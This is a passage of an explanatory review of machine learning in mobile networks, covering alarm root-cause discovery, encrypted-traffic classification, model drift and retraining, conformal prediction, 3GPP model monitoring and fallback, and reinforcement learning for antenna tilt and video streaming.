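Here α is the strength of the effect and β is how quickly it fades. Suppose a "cell down" alarm normally occurs 0.01 times an hour, and a "link lost" alarm adds α = 2 per hour to that rate, with β = 4 per hour. Right after a lost link, the rate of "cell down" alarms is about 200 times normal, and the increase halves about every 10 minutes. On average, each lost link triggers α/β = 0.5 "cell down" alarms. If the best estimate of α for a pair of alarms is zero, the graph has no arrow for that pair.

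The basic version treats each device separately, which can produce false causal arrows. *THP* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Guangdong University of Technology and Huawei, gives an abstract example. In concrete terms, suppose a power fault at site 1 causes two alarms at neighbouring site 2, first a link alarm and a little later a clock alarm. Anyone looking only at site 2 would see no sign of the power fault and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the link alarm causes the clock alarm. A technician who acted on that conclusion would repair the link without fixing the clock.

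Their method therefore includes the map of physical connections. An alarm can raise the rate of other alarms on its own device, on direct neighbours and on devices further away, with a separate strength for each distance. The software starts with no arrows. At each step it adds, deletes or reverses one arrow, choosing the change that most improves the fit after a penalty for extra arrows.

Cai and colleagues tested it on a week of data from a real city network, which contained 228,030 alarms of 18 types from 3,087 devices. It found 39% of the true arrows (recall), and 73% of the arrows it drew were correct (precision). Without the map, recall fell to 36% and precision to 57%, so the map mainly prevents false arrows. Cai and colleagues suspect recall was low because a week is too short for weak effects to show.

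Zhang, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Influence-based Approach for Root Cause Alarm Discovery in Telecom Networks*, went on to identify the root alarm in each incident. The team, also at Huawei, used 672,639 alarms recorded from 3,818 devices in a Chinese city between August and October 2018. They first fitted a Hawkes process, then removed arrows between alarm types that were statistically independent after accounting for other types. Precision was 63% and recall 59% on the 15 alarm types for which experts knew the true arrows.

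For each incident, the software then keeps only the alarms that occurred and estimates how many others each could have triggered, directly or through a chain. It ranks the alarms by this estimate, highest first. In 6,000 incidents where the root alarm was known, that alarm ranked first in 61.8% of cases and in the top five in 96.1%.

A list of five that nearly always contains the answer is useful to an engineer, but a closed loop that repaired the first item on the list would repair the wrong thing 38% of the time. The figures also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues added all 44 known true arrows to the graph before this test, although they say they used no expert knowledge. An operator who didn't know the true arrows would start from the less accurate graph that the software learned.

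### Causal discovery in 2026

Real alarm data is still difficult because several alarms may act together as one cause, and some alarms never reach the log. *Resilient Concurrent Causal Discovery for Topological Event Sequences* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems, which were weaknesses of earlier methods. Its model uses how long each alarm lasted and which others were active at the time. During training, the software hides some alarms and the model has to fill them in from context, so that it depends less on a complete record.

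The experiments used artificial data and two real datasets that Huawei and Peking University released, with 24 and 25 alarm types. The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

| Method | F1, artificial data | F1, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 0.84 and 0.88 | 0.53 and 0.50 |
| CausalNET, the best earlier method on the real data | 0.64 and 0.63 | 0.48 and 0.45 |
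| Cai and colleagues | 0.64 and 0.86 | 0.12 and 0.14 |

The new method tolerates missing data well. With 20% of the alarms deleted, it still scored 0.48 and 0.49 on the real datasets. These scores are not far above the roughly 0.40 that drawing every possible arrow would get, since the published figures imply that about a quarter of all possible arrows in these datasets are real. Two of the earlier methods drew almost every possible arrow on the second dataset, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The new method's precision was 0.41 and 0.37, so around six in ten of its arrows were wrong.

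The gap between artificial and real data probably arises because the program that generates the artificial alarms follows much the same kind of process as the models assume, and real networks do not. The scores from 2021 come from other datasets, so they can't show how much the field has improved since. The method of Cai and colleagues, which scored 0.51 on its original data, did much worse here because it found only 7% to 8% of the true arrows. An operator would have to test any such method on its own alarms before relying on it.

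Tian and colleagues also gave the task to three general language models, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini 3.0 and ChatGPT 5.1. On the first real dataset, the best of them scored 0.18. Newer models have replaced all three, and operators now try language models on root-cause analysis as agents that can query the network.

### Two hundred applications on a real network

Operators used to tell a video call from a download by reading packet contents. Encryption increasingly prevents this, so classifiers have to rely on features that remain visible, such as packet sizes.

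Academic classifiers often reported over 99% accuracy, but usually on only 10 to 50 applications. *Deep Learning and Zero-Day Traffic Classification* (Yang, Finamore and colleagues, 2021) tested classification at the scale of a commercial product. The data, collected over four weeks at four Huawei customer sites in China, contained 10.5 million flows (a flow is one connection between two machines) and 10.6 terabytes of traffic. A Huawei tool that inspects packets had labelled the flows with 3,231 applications, which was possible because much of the traffic was not encrypted. As encryption spreads, fewer such labels will be available to train classifiers, even as the classifiers become more useful.

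The top 50 applications made up 68% of flows, and the top 200 made up 94%. Yang and colleagues trained on those 200 and kept 635 less common ones, each with at least 100 flows, to serve as unknown applications. They discarded the rest, which made up well under 1% of the traffic.

The classifier received only the size and direction of the first 100 packets of a TCP flow or the first 10 of a UDP flow. TCP is the protocol behind most web traffic, and many calls and games use UDP. The inputs excluded packet timing because it depends on the distance between the two machines as well as on the application. The classifier was a small convolutional neural network, a type that detects short patterns anywhere in a sequence. The comparison model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and was trained on the same inputs.

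With 50 applications, the neural network and the trees both reached about 99% accuracy, as in the academic papers. With 200, accuracy fell to about 90%. It dropped even for the 10 most popular applications, because each could now be confused with more applications. The neural network had no clear advantage over the trees. Yang and colleagues could make either method look better by adjusting the size of the trees, which casts doubt on papers that report better results for deep learning after tuning only one of the methods.

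Many of the errors were harmless. The classifier mislabelled 5.6% of the flows from Baidu's search service, but most of these (3.9% of the flows) were assigned to other Baidu services. It was less accurate than average on less popular applications. The same application could also look different from one site to another. One video service produced different packet sizes on a home network and on a company campus, so the training data has to include both.

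Model size was less of a problem than the literature suggested. The models needed 5,000 to 7,000 weights (adjustable numbers) per application, while the smallest earlier neural network in the comparison used about 61,000. All 200 applications together would need 1 to 1.4 million weights, few enough to plausibly run on network equipment.

### Applications absent from the training data

A classifier trained on 200 applications has to label all traffic as one of those 200, even traffic from a game it was never trained on. Such traffic is an out-of-distribution input, which network engineers call "zero-day" traffic. The classifier needs a second function that can reject the answer and mark the flow as unknown.

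The simplest one is a confidence threshold. For each application *k* the network computes a score *v*ₖ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

P(*k*) = e^(*v*ₖ) / (e^(*v*₁) + e^(*v*₂) + … + e^(*v*₂₀₀))

If the highest P is below a threshold, say 0.95, the classifier answers "unknown". This catches flows that resemble two applications about equally. It often fails on flows that resemble none. A made-up example with three applications shows why:

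| Flow | Scores for video, call, game | Softmax value for video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% |
| Unknown application, low scores for everything | 3, −3, −4 | 99.7% |
| Unknown application, extreme packet sizes | 16, 4, 2 | 99.999% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The second flow scores 5 points lower than the first on every application, but the differences are the same, so the confidence is too. The third flow's scores are twice those of the first, which doubles the differences and pushes the confidence even closer to 100%. The softmax values must add up to 1 across the known applications, which leaves nothing for "none of these". All three flows pass the threshold, and raising it to 99.5% would not help.

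Yang and colleagues compared this threshold with three other methods and one of their own, GradBP. OpenMax adds an artificial "unknown" category to the formula. Two clustering methods measure how far a flow lies from groups of familiar ones, using either the raw packet sizes or the network's internal representation of them. GradBP uses a calculation from training, which measures how much the network would have to change to fit the correct label better. It applies this calculation to a new flow, treating the network's own answer as the correct label, without changing the network. A large required change suggests that the flow is unlike anything in the training data.

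When each method was set to wrongly reject 1% of flows from known applications, GradBP caught 79.2% of flows from unknown ones, and no other method caught more than 11%. GradBP also flagged at least one flow from 90.1% of the unknown applications, compared with 43.5% for the next best method. GradBP did better on UDP, where it caught 96% of unknown flows while rejecting 0.1% of known ones.

It isn't obvious why the gap is so large. The usual training method calculates the correction from the softmax values, so an overconfident answer should produce a small correction. GradBP's advantage may come from the network's weights and internal activity, which it uses and a plain threshold does not.

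The whole dataset has about 9.9 million flows from known applications and half a million from unknown ones. At these percentages, GradBP would correctly reject about 400,000 flows and wrongly reject 99,000, so four in five of its rejections would be right. A method that catches 11% of unknown flows would correctly reject 55,000 and also wrongly reject 99,000, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. Even with GradBP, about 100,000 unknown flows would keep a wrong label.

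GradBP took about 0.01 milliseconds per flow, compared with over 4 for the clustering methods. However, Yang and colleagues measured this on a data-centre graphics card, not on the ordinary processors that Rossi and Zhang describe. The test was also easier than real use because the "unknown" applications were less popular ones from the same sites and the same four weeks, whereas an operator has to cope with applications that do not exist yet. The figures date from 2021, so they are weak evidence about the best classifiers of 2026. Later audits of traffic classifiers raised the more basic question of whether high accuracy came from shortcuts in the data.

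After a flow is rejected, someone still has to identify the new application and add it to the model, usually with few examples. The 200 known applications had about 50,000 flows each on average, and the 635 others only about 750. Rossi and Zhang placed this kind of detection halfway between a model that engineers train once and one they keep retraining.

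## Models that lose accuracy as the network changes

Early projects mostly trained their models once, before deployment. Traffic follows daily and weekly patterns, so it was reasonable to expect a model trained on enough history to stay accurate, but researchers rarely tested this. Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) noted in *LEAF* that earlier studies had generally trained and evaluated their models on one fixed dataset. Such a test doesn't measure how long a model stays accurate.

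### Two kinds of drift

In covariate shift, the distribution of a model's inputs, P(*x*), changes, so some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between the inputs and the correct output *y*, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. In concept drift, P(*y*|*x*) changes. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) calls the first virtual drift and the second real drift, and many papers on networks use "concept drift" for both.

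Suppose a model estimates a phone's download speed from its signal strength and the load on its cell. When a popular new phone has a better antenna, strong signals become more common, but the speed at a given signal strength and load stays the same. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and it reduces accuracy only if such readings were rare in the model's training data. When a software upgrade lets the base station share its capacity more efficiently, the same signal strength and load give a higher speed. This change in the relationship between inputs and output is called concept drift, and it makes the model wrong even on familiar inputs. A lockdown causes both, because load moves from offices to suburbs and a model that forecasts traffic from the calendar can no longer rely on Monday morning bringing commuters.

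An input of an unknown kind, such as traffic from an application absent from the training data, is an extreme case of a change in P(*x*). Most drift is harder to notice because each input still looks ordinary on its own.

### Four years in one American city

Liu and colleagues, three of whom worked at Verizon, studied daily records from a major US carrier's 4G base stations in and around one city, and published the final version of the study in 2023. The records run from January 2018 to March 2022, with 224 indicators for each base station. One dataset follows the same 412 base stations throughout, while a larger one grows to 898 as the carrier builds more.

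The models forecast six indicators 180 days ahead, because an operator needs at least that long to plan and build capacity. The error measure is

normalised error = √(average of (forecast − actual)²) / (largest value − smallest value)

and a result below 0.1 counts as very good.

Models trained on data up to July 2018 lost accuracy at different times for different indicators. For download volume, the error jumped in April 2020 with the lockdown, returned to normal late that year, then climbed again from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022. Four types of model showed this same pattern. For the peak number of active users, the error was worst in the second half of 2019, when some of the data was missing, so a gap in telemetry reduced accuracy as much as a change in the network did.

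Training on a longer history did not help either. A model trained on two weeks of data did about as well as one trained on a year, and training it was 18 times faster. (It is unclear where a year of data came from, since the records begin only six months before the stated training date, but a model trained on three months drifted in much the same way.) From mid-March to November 2020, the model overestimated traffic at busy base stations because people at home during lockdown were using broadband instead, a change that data from 2018 could not have included. An operator that relied on the forecast might have built unneeded capacity.

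The usual remedy is to retrain the model on a schedule. Liu and colleagues tried five schedules, retraining each time on the latest 14 days of data. The table gives the change in average error compared with never retraining, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Retrained every | Number of retrainings | Download volume | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40% | +48% | −0.4% |
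| 30 days | 39 | −31% | −0.8% | +2.8% |
| 90 days | 13 | −17% | +7.9% | +42% |
| 180 days | 6 | −12% | −4.2% | +76% |
| 365 days | 3 | −2.3% | −6.0% | +6.1% |

More retraining improved the forecasts for download volume and, broadly, for the three indicators left out here. But it often worsened the forecasts for dropped calls and voice gaps, which come in bursts. Two weeks of data may contain an unusual burst or none at all, and a model retrained on them replaces one that had learned from a more typical fortnight. Retraining can also hurt when a sudden change is temporary. A model retrained in the middle of a lockdown learns lockdown traffic and applies it to a date six months later, when people may be commuting again.

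The exact size of the harm is uncertain. The paper's main text gives +42% for voice gaps on the 90-day schedule, but an appendix gives −2.7% for what appears to be the same test. Results for bursty indicators evidently depend a lot on details of the run.

### How a drift detector works

A detector tries to retrain only when something has changed. The one in LEAF, called KSWIN, monitors the model's errors and compares recent ones with older ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The steps are easy to follow with ten made-up daily errors from each period:

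| Period | Errors, sorted |
|---|---|
| Older | 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 |
| Recent | 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18 |

1. For each error value, work out what share of each row lies at or below it. At 0.08, this is 7 of the 10 older errors but only 1 of the 10 recent ones, a gap of 0.6.
2. Find the largest gap. It is at 0.11, where the shares are 10 of 10 and 3 of 10, a gap of 0.7.
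3. Compare it with what chance would produce. If nothing had changed and the errors were independent, a gap of 0.7 or more would occur about 1.2% of the time.
4. If that probability is below a limit set in advance, say 5%, report drift.

As in fault detection, false alarms add up across many tests. An operator that tested 1,000 models daily, with the alarm set at a gap of 0.7, would get about 12 false drift alarms a day, and each could trigger an unnecessary retraining. Daily errors are also not independent, since several of the indicators had weekly patterns. Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, list sensitivity to noise among the main weaknesses of existing detectors on 5G data. Liu and colleagues tried five other detectors and found KSWIN the most effective on their data. But they had no record of when drift had occurred, so they could only check KSWIN's alarms against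 known events such as the lockdown.

Measuring a model's errors requires knowing the correct answers. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a wrong 180-day forecast can mislead planners for six months first. In fault diagnosis, where labels are scarce, the correct answers may never be known. Some systems therefore monitor only the inputs. *DRST* (2025), for example, describes software that compares recent inputs with earlier ones in a sliding window and chooses an update to suit the change, from light retuning to full retraining. This method can't detect pure concept drift, in which the correct output for a given input changes but the inputs don't. For example, a software upgrade may change the speed that each signal reading allows without changing the readings. The method can also raise an alarm over a change that doesn't make the model less accurate.

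### Scheduled, triggered and continual retraining

LEAF decides both when to retrain a model and what data to use. After an alarm, it works out which inputs matter most to the model, groups those whose values change together, and selects one from each group. It divides each selected input's range into narrow bands and calculates the model's error in each. Then it discards part of the old training data and refills the set with extra examples from the bands with the largest errors.

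This analysis found that the worst errors in early 2022 were at base stations with high past traffic. In one traffic range, errors were more than ten times as large as on the training data, and above a certain volume the training data had no examples. So part of what the paper calls concept drift was covariate shift. Most of the largest errors came from suburban sites, where people's movements had changed after the winter break.

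This table compares three approaches on the 412 fixed base stations, using CatBoost, a decision-tree method. It again shows the change in error relative to a model that is never retrained, with the number of retrainings in brackets.

| Indicator | Every 30 days | When drift is detected | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −29.6% (39) | −31.8% (27) | −32.7% (28) |
| Peak active users | −44.9% (39) | −35.1% (25) | −46.6% (35) |
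| Download speed | −20.0% (39) | −23.8% (28) | −24.3% (31) |
| Connection success | −35.4% (39) | −38.4% (25) | −38.4% (31) |
| Dropped calls | +2.4% (39) | −4.2% (17) | −3.6% (9) |
| Gaps in voice calls | +3.4% (39) | +44.6% (17) | −6.2% (19) |

For download volume, download speed and connection success, nearly all the gain over the monthly schedule came from better-timed retraining, and choosing the data carefully added less than one percentage point. LEAF helped most where triggered retraining did badly, especially on voice gaps. In those cases, plain triggered retraining replaced the model with one trained on whatever data had triggered the retraining.

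Liu and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to their claim that LEAF "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. On the growing network, plain triggered retraining beat the basic version of LEAF on four of the six indicators. The best of several LEAF configurations won on five, but an operator would not know in advance which configuration that was. With a nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts from the most similar past cases, LEAF was the best of the three on only one indicator, and there it still did worse than no retraining. All the results come from one metropolitan area.

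*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) supports retraining models only when a detector finds a change in the data. It compares this method with monthly retraining, an industrial partner's existing practice for capacity forecasts. Retraining only after a detected change reduced the time spent on updates, and in most cases accuracy barely fell. The time saved matters more as the number of models grows, because someone has to maintain each one.

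Continual retraining updates the model a little with each batch of new data. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) combines this with a statistical test of whether the model's recent errors still fit their usual distribution. The software makes small adjustments while they do, and switches to a more aggressive update when they don't.

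Any automatic retraining policy has trouble telling a change in the network from a fault. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) treats a sharp drop in a model's accuracy on new data as a sign of a problem in the network, and a drop in many models at once as a sign of a regional problem. A retraining system treats the same drop as a sign that the model is out of date. If a damaged antenna cuts a cell's traffic for three weeks, a model that keeps updating will learn the low traffic as normal and stop flagging it. Before the model is retrained, an engineer needs to review the drop, or the system at least needs to check it against open fault reports, but continual updating leaves little opportunity for either.

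### Conformal prediction

A forecast could also come with a range that shows how far to trust it. Conformal prediction calculates such a range from a model's past errors, without assuming anything about how the model works.

Suppose a model forecasts the evening traffic of cell A, by the railway station, and engineers want a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. They take 99 evenings that the model did not train on, calculate how far off each forecast was, and sort the 99 errors. If the 90th smallest error is 12 gigabytes and tonight's forecast is 80 gigabytes, the range is 68 to 92 gigabytes.

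Tonight's error and the 99 past errors make 100. If tonight is like the other evenings, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st, the smallest, to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or lower, which means being no larger than 12 gigabytes. With *n* past errors and a target of 90%, the rank to use is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. A poor model has the same guarantee as a good one, but its range is wider.

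The argument holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, and drift breaks this condition. If a lockdown doubles all the errors, tonight's error stays within 12 gigabytes only when it would have been within 6 before. If half the old errors were that small, the range now contains the true value 50% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the ranges contain the true value less often than stated when hard cases become more common, and more often when easy cases do.

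Weighting the past errors can correct for covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) defines the weight as the probability of an input now divided by its probability in the old data. Suppose match days at a nearby stadium made up 5% of the 99 evenings but make up 20% of evenings now. Each match-day error then counts 0.20/0.05 = 4 times, and every other error counts 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right, but it does not help with concept drift, where the errors grow on the same kind of evening. For gradual drift of an unknown kind, a variant gives recent errors more weight.

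Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the need for exchangeability. Their method adjusts the allowed share of misses after every forecast:

next allowance = current allowance + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if not, and γ sets how fast the allowance adjusts. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the allowance from 0.10 to 0.082, and the next range uses the 92nd smallest error instead of the 90th. A hit raises the allowance by only 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss.

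The share of misses must then approach 10% in the long run, whatever the data. If the allowance falls below 0, the range covers every possible value and misses stop. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and every forecast misses. The allowance therefore stays between −0.02 and 1.02, so it can move at most 0.92 from its starting value of 0.10. After *T* forecasts, the gap between the actual miss rate and 10% is at most 0.92/(0.02 × *T*). After a year, this limit is still 12.6 percentage points with one forecast a day, which is a weak guarantee, but 0.13 points with one every 15 minutes.

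The adaptive method restores the 90% success rate on average over a long period, but it doesn't guarantee a 90% chance on any particular evening. Misses can still cluster in the first weeks of a lockdown, when the forecasts matter most. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each forecast was right, so it suits fast loops better than capacity plans made 180 days ahead.

### Monitoring, switching and fallback in the radio standard

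There is time to retrain a model that forecasts capacity, but not one that works on the radio link between a phone and a base station. A phone typically reports the state of its radio channel every 40 to 160 milliseconds, and a moving phone's report can be out of date before the base station uses it. 3GPP has studied using machine learning to predict or compress these reports, choose the best antenna beam, and locate the phone.

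*AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the standards work across three releases. Release 18 was a study, and Release 19 turned part of it into binding specifications. The core radio work for Release 19 was completed in 2025, while work on performance and phone tests continues through 2026. Release 20, due to run through 2027, adds compression that needs one model in the phone and a matching one in the base station.

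The life cycle starts with monitoring. The base station schedules extra reference signals so that the model's predictions can be compared with real measurements. For beams, one indicator is how often the model's predictions included at least one of the best measured beams in recent checks. Each check uses some of the radio capacity that prediction was supposed to save, so more monitoring reduces the saving.

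If performance drops, the network can switch to another stored model or fall back to the ordinary method without AI. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes two ways of controlling this that 3GPP studied. The network can turn a function on or off by name, or the phone and network can refer to a particular model by an identity number. Huang and colleagues propose that a controller near the base station handle switching and temporary fallback, and the slower management system handle retraining if the problem persists.

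Huang and colleagues tested model switching on compressed channel reports, with one model trained for small street-level cells and another for large rooftop cells. When the surroundings changed from street-level to rooftop cells, switching models improved the quality of the reconstructed reports by about 10%. Quality could also rise with the wrong model still in place, because the rooftop channel is simpler. A monitor that detects only drops in performance would have missed the change. They recommend monitoring the inputs as well, whereas 3GPP has concentrated on outputs. Monitoring performance alone could also trigger a switch that would not help, because predictions get worse when the signal weakens, even if the model still suits its surroundings.

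The Release 19 and 20 work plans set no limit on how long a switch or fallback may take. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, simulated what delay does. A trusted controller handed over to one of 150 new ones, of widely varying quality, just as conditions changed. Kumar measured the total shortfall in service afterwards, averaged over all 150:

| Way of introducing the new controller | No delay | 5 steps' delay | 40 steps' delay |
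|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch, no correction | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Return to the old controller if performance crosses a limit | 20.5 | 46.3 | not reported |
| Gradual blending, backing off if the system becomes unstable | 7.6 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

A delay of five steps removed nearly all the benefit of going back to the old controller. The simulation has a single, very simplified cell, and its steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, so it can't show how fast a real network must be. It does show that a fallback can be available and still come too late. Kumar argues that each device should be able to fall back by itself after a timeout, since the command to do so may never arrive. Fallback remains possible only if the ordinary method stays in the equipment. In its 6G work, 3GPP keeps this option open by requiring that the system also be able to operate without AI.

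### Tests of generalisation

A phone maker could tune a model to the conditions of an official test, so that the phone passes but performs badly in everyday use. 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (August 2025), backed by most of the large vendors, addresses this by having the same phone configuration tested under several conditions. The candidate conditions include speed, indoor and outdoor use, signal quality and the layout of the base station's antennas. The model has to reach a minimum performance level in the chosen conditions without getting significantly worse in others, but the text leaves the meaning of "significantly" to be decided case by case.

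Training on varied data helps with such tests but reduces performance somewhat. A 3GPP contribution from the same meeting reported that a channel predictor trained on a mix of speeds works across those speeds, though less well than it otherwise could.

According to 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (February 2026), a draft of agreements, the tests for channel prediction now also use a second type of simulated channel. Under the 2025 text, conditions stay fixed during each test, so the tests measure whether a model copes with different surroundings, but not whether the phone notices a change and reacts to it.

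That task falls to monitoring in the field, which also has to catch problems with models updated after the phone is sold. Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* describes thorough testing of every update before release as almost impossible, and suggests checks on the device before a new model can be activated. The 2025 text prioritizes monitoring after activation, yet the February 2026 draft specifies no accuracy measure for monitoring channel prediction in Release 19. Phones can thus pass every test while their monitors differ in how well they detect a failing model. Nokia had wanted both monitoring accuracy and reaction time to be testable.

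### Moving a model to another region or vendor

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* that most studies of learned models for the radio link train and test on a single dataset. 3GPP defines three harder cases: testing on a second dataset without adjustment, adjusting the model with some data from the second dataset first, and training on a mixture from the start. Gao and colleagues tested models for compressed channel reports on data from two simulators. One traces radio paths through a detailed model of a place, and the other draws channels at random from statistical rules. Models trained on data from one simulator failed badly on data from the other without adjustment, but further training on data from the second simulator recovered most of the lost accuracy. Models built on attention, which learn which parts of the input to relate to each other, transferred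 better than older designs.

An operator that buys a model trained elsewhere should therefore expect to collect local data and retrain the model. But switching simulators only approximates moving to a new region. Two real cities might differ less than two simulators do, or they might differ in ways that neither simulator includes, such as the mix of phones.

For the August 2025 text, vendors tested two-sided compression, in which the phone's encoder shortens the channel report and the base station's decoder restores it. The encoder and decoder will often come from different companies. Each company generated its own training data under the same agreed simulation settings, then trained an encoder to work with another company's fixed decoder. The pairs worked, but the quality of the restored report varied by as much as 30% to 50% depending on whose data was used for training and testing. When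 all the companies trained and tested on a shared mixture of five companies' data, the results stayed within about 2% of the average.

The agreed settings were evidently not enough to make the data consistent, even in simulation and among companies trying to cooperate. 3GPP's text therefore recommends that all makers of test equipment use the same dataset and a fully specified decoder structure. Huang and colleagues warn that standard reference models leave vendors less freedom to adapt to local surroundings and delay better designs until the standard is updated.

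## Reinforcement learning, from the simulator to live cells

Unlike a forecast, the output of a learned controller changes the network. Researchers mostly train such controllers by reinforcement learning (RL), which uses trial and reward instead of labelled examples. RL takes a great many trials, and many of them go badly, so researchers ran them in simulators and expected the resulting controllers to work on real networks too.

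### Tilting an antenna by trial and reward

A base station's antenna points slightly below the horizon, and operators can change the angle remotely. Tilting it further down strengthens the signal near the mast and lets the cell serve more users, but it can leave a gap in coverage at the cell's edge. Tilting it up covers a larger area with less capacity, and the signal may spill into neighbouring cells.

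Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Ericsson and the university KTH in Stockholm, describe this task in the terms that RL uses. The *state* is what the controller observes, here the current tilt and three scores between 0 and 1 for the cell's coverage, capacity and signal quality. The *action* is to tilt up by a fixed step, tilt down by the same step, or do nothing. The *reward* is a number that grades the result:

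reward = log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²)

The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time, and every cell then runs the same policy.

The controller learns by keeping an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new Q = old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

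Here η sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate for tilting down is 5.0, the reward is 0.8, and the best estimate in the next state is 5.5. With γ = 0.9, the target for the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.75. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to that target, from 5.0 to 5.075.

The controller learns what an action does only by taking it, so it sometimes has to explore, which means choosing actions that look worse than the best one found so far. Exploration can open a coverage gap, which cuts off calls on a live network but harms nobody in a simulator.

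### A reward that can favour a coverage gap

A policy pursues the formula it was given, which may differ from what the operator wants. Take two made-up settings for the same cell, graded with the reward above:

| Setting | Coverage | Capacity | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Tilted further down | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

Squaring makes one high score count for more than two middling ones, so a controller trained on this reward would halve coverage whenever doing so raised capacity by the same amount.

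*Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020), another study from Ericsson and KTH, grades tilt changes differently. It uses one alarm value for coverage and one for capacity, where 0 is good and 1 is bad, and its example of a loss is the rise in whichever alarm is worse. If each alarm is 1 minus the score in the table, the worse alarm rises from 0.4 to 0.7, a loss of 0.3. The same tilt change earns a higher reward under the earlier formula but a penalty under this one, which protects the weakest indicator but gives no credit for improving the better one. Engineers have to decide how much coverage at the edge they would give up for capacity in the centre, because more training can't settle that trade-off.

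### A randomised trial on video streaming

Video streaming provided a hard test of whether simulator training carries over to real use. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several quality levels. Software picks the level of the next chunk. If the level is too high, the chunk arrives late and playback stalls, and if it is too low, the picture is needlessly poor.

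Pensieve, a controller for this task, learned by RL in a simulator that replayed recorded connection speeds. Its designers reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) tested it on Puffer, a free Stanford website that streams live television. The site randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms, and viewers did not know which one. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

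| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Conventional controller with a forecast learned on Puffer | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | Conventional controller with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Policy learned by RL in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
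| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve delivered a worse picture than BBA, the simple rule. It stalled slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. Only about 4% of streams stalled, so even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the margin of error on stalls was 13% to 21%. Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about two years of video to tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier papers had claimed gains of that size after hours or days of real-world testing.

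Facebook had a similar result. An earlier draft of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports that a scheme like Pensieve raised the bitrate there by 1.6% in a test of 30 million streams, with no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

Fugu, Yan and colleagues' own system, uses machine learning only for forecasting. A neural network estimates the probabilities of different delivery times for each version of the next chunks, and a conventional controller uses these forecasts to plan about five chunks ahead. Each forecast can be checked against the real delivery time moments later, so ordinary use of the site produces labelled training data and no simulator is needed.

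The team also trained a copy of Fugu in emulation, where the real streaming software runs over an artificial connection. On the live site, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm. Both versions of Fugu had the same design, so this is strong evidence that the source of the training data mattered.

Other factors mattered too. In early 2020 Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer. The new version beat the old one but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. One likely reason is that a recording shows the speed a connection had, but not how the connection would have handled a larger chunk. An RL policy needs an environment that reacts to its choices, and a replayed recording reacts only crudely.

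The trial doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because Pensieve optimized for bitrate rather than picture quality and had less information about upcoming chunks than the other algorithms. All the video also came from one university server. But the ranking was quite different from the one in emulation, where Pensieve had stalled the least.

Versions of Fugu up to 11 months old did as well as one retrained every day, so frequent retraining does not explain its good performance. The base-station forecasts lost accuracy within two years, perhaps because a mobile network changes more than a video audience does.

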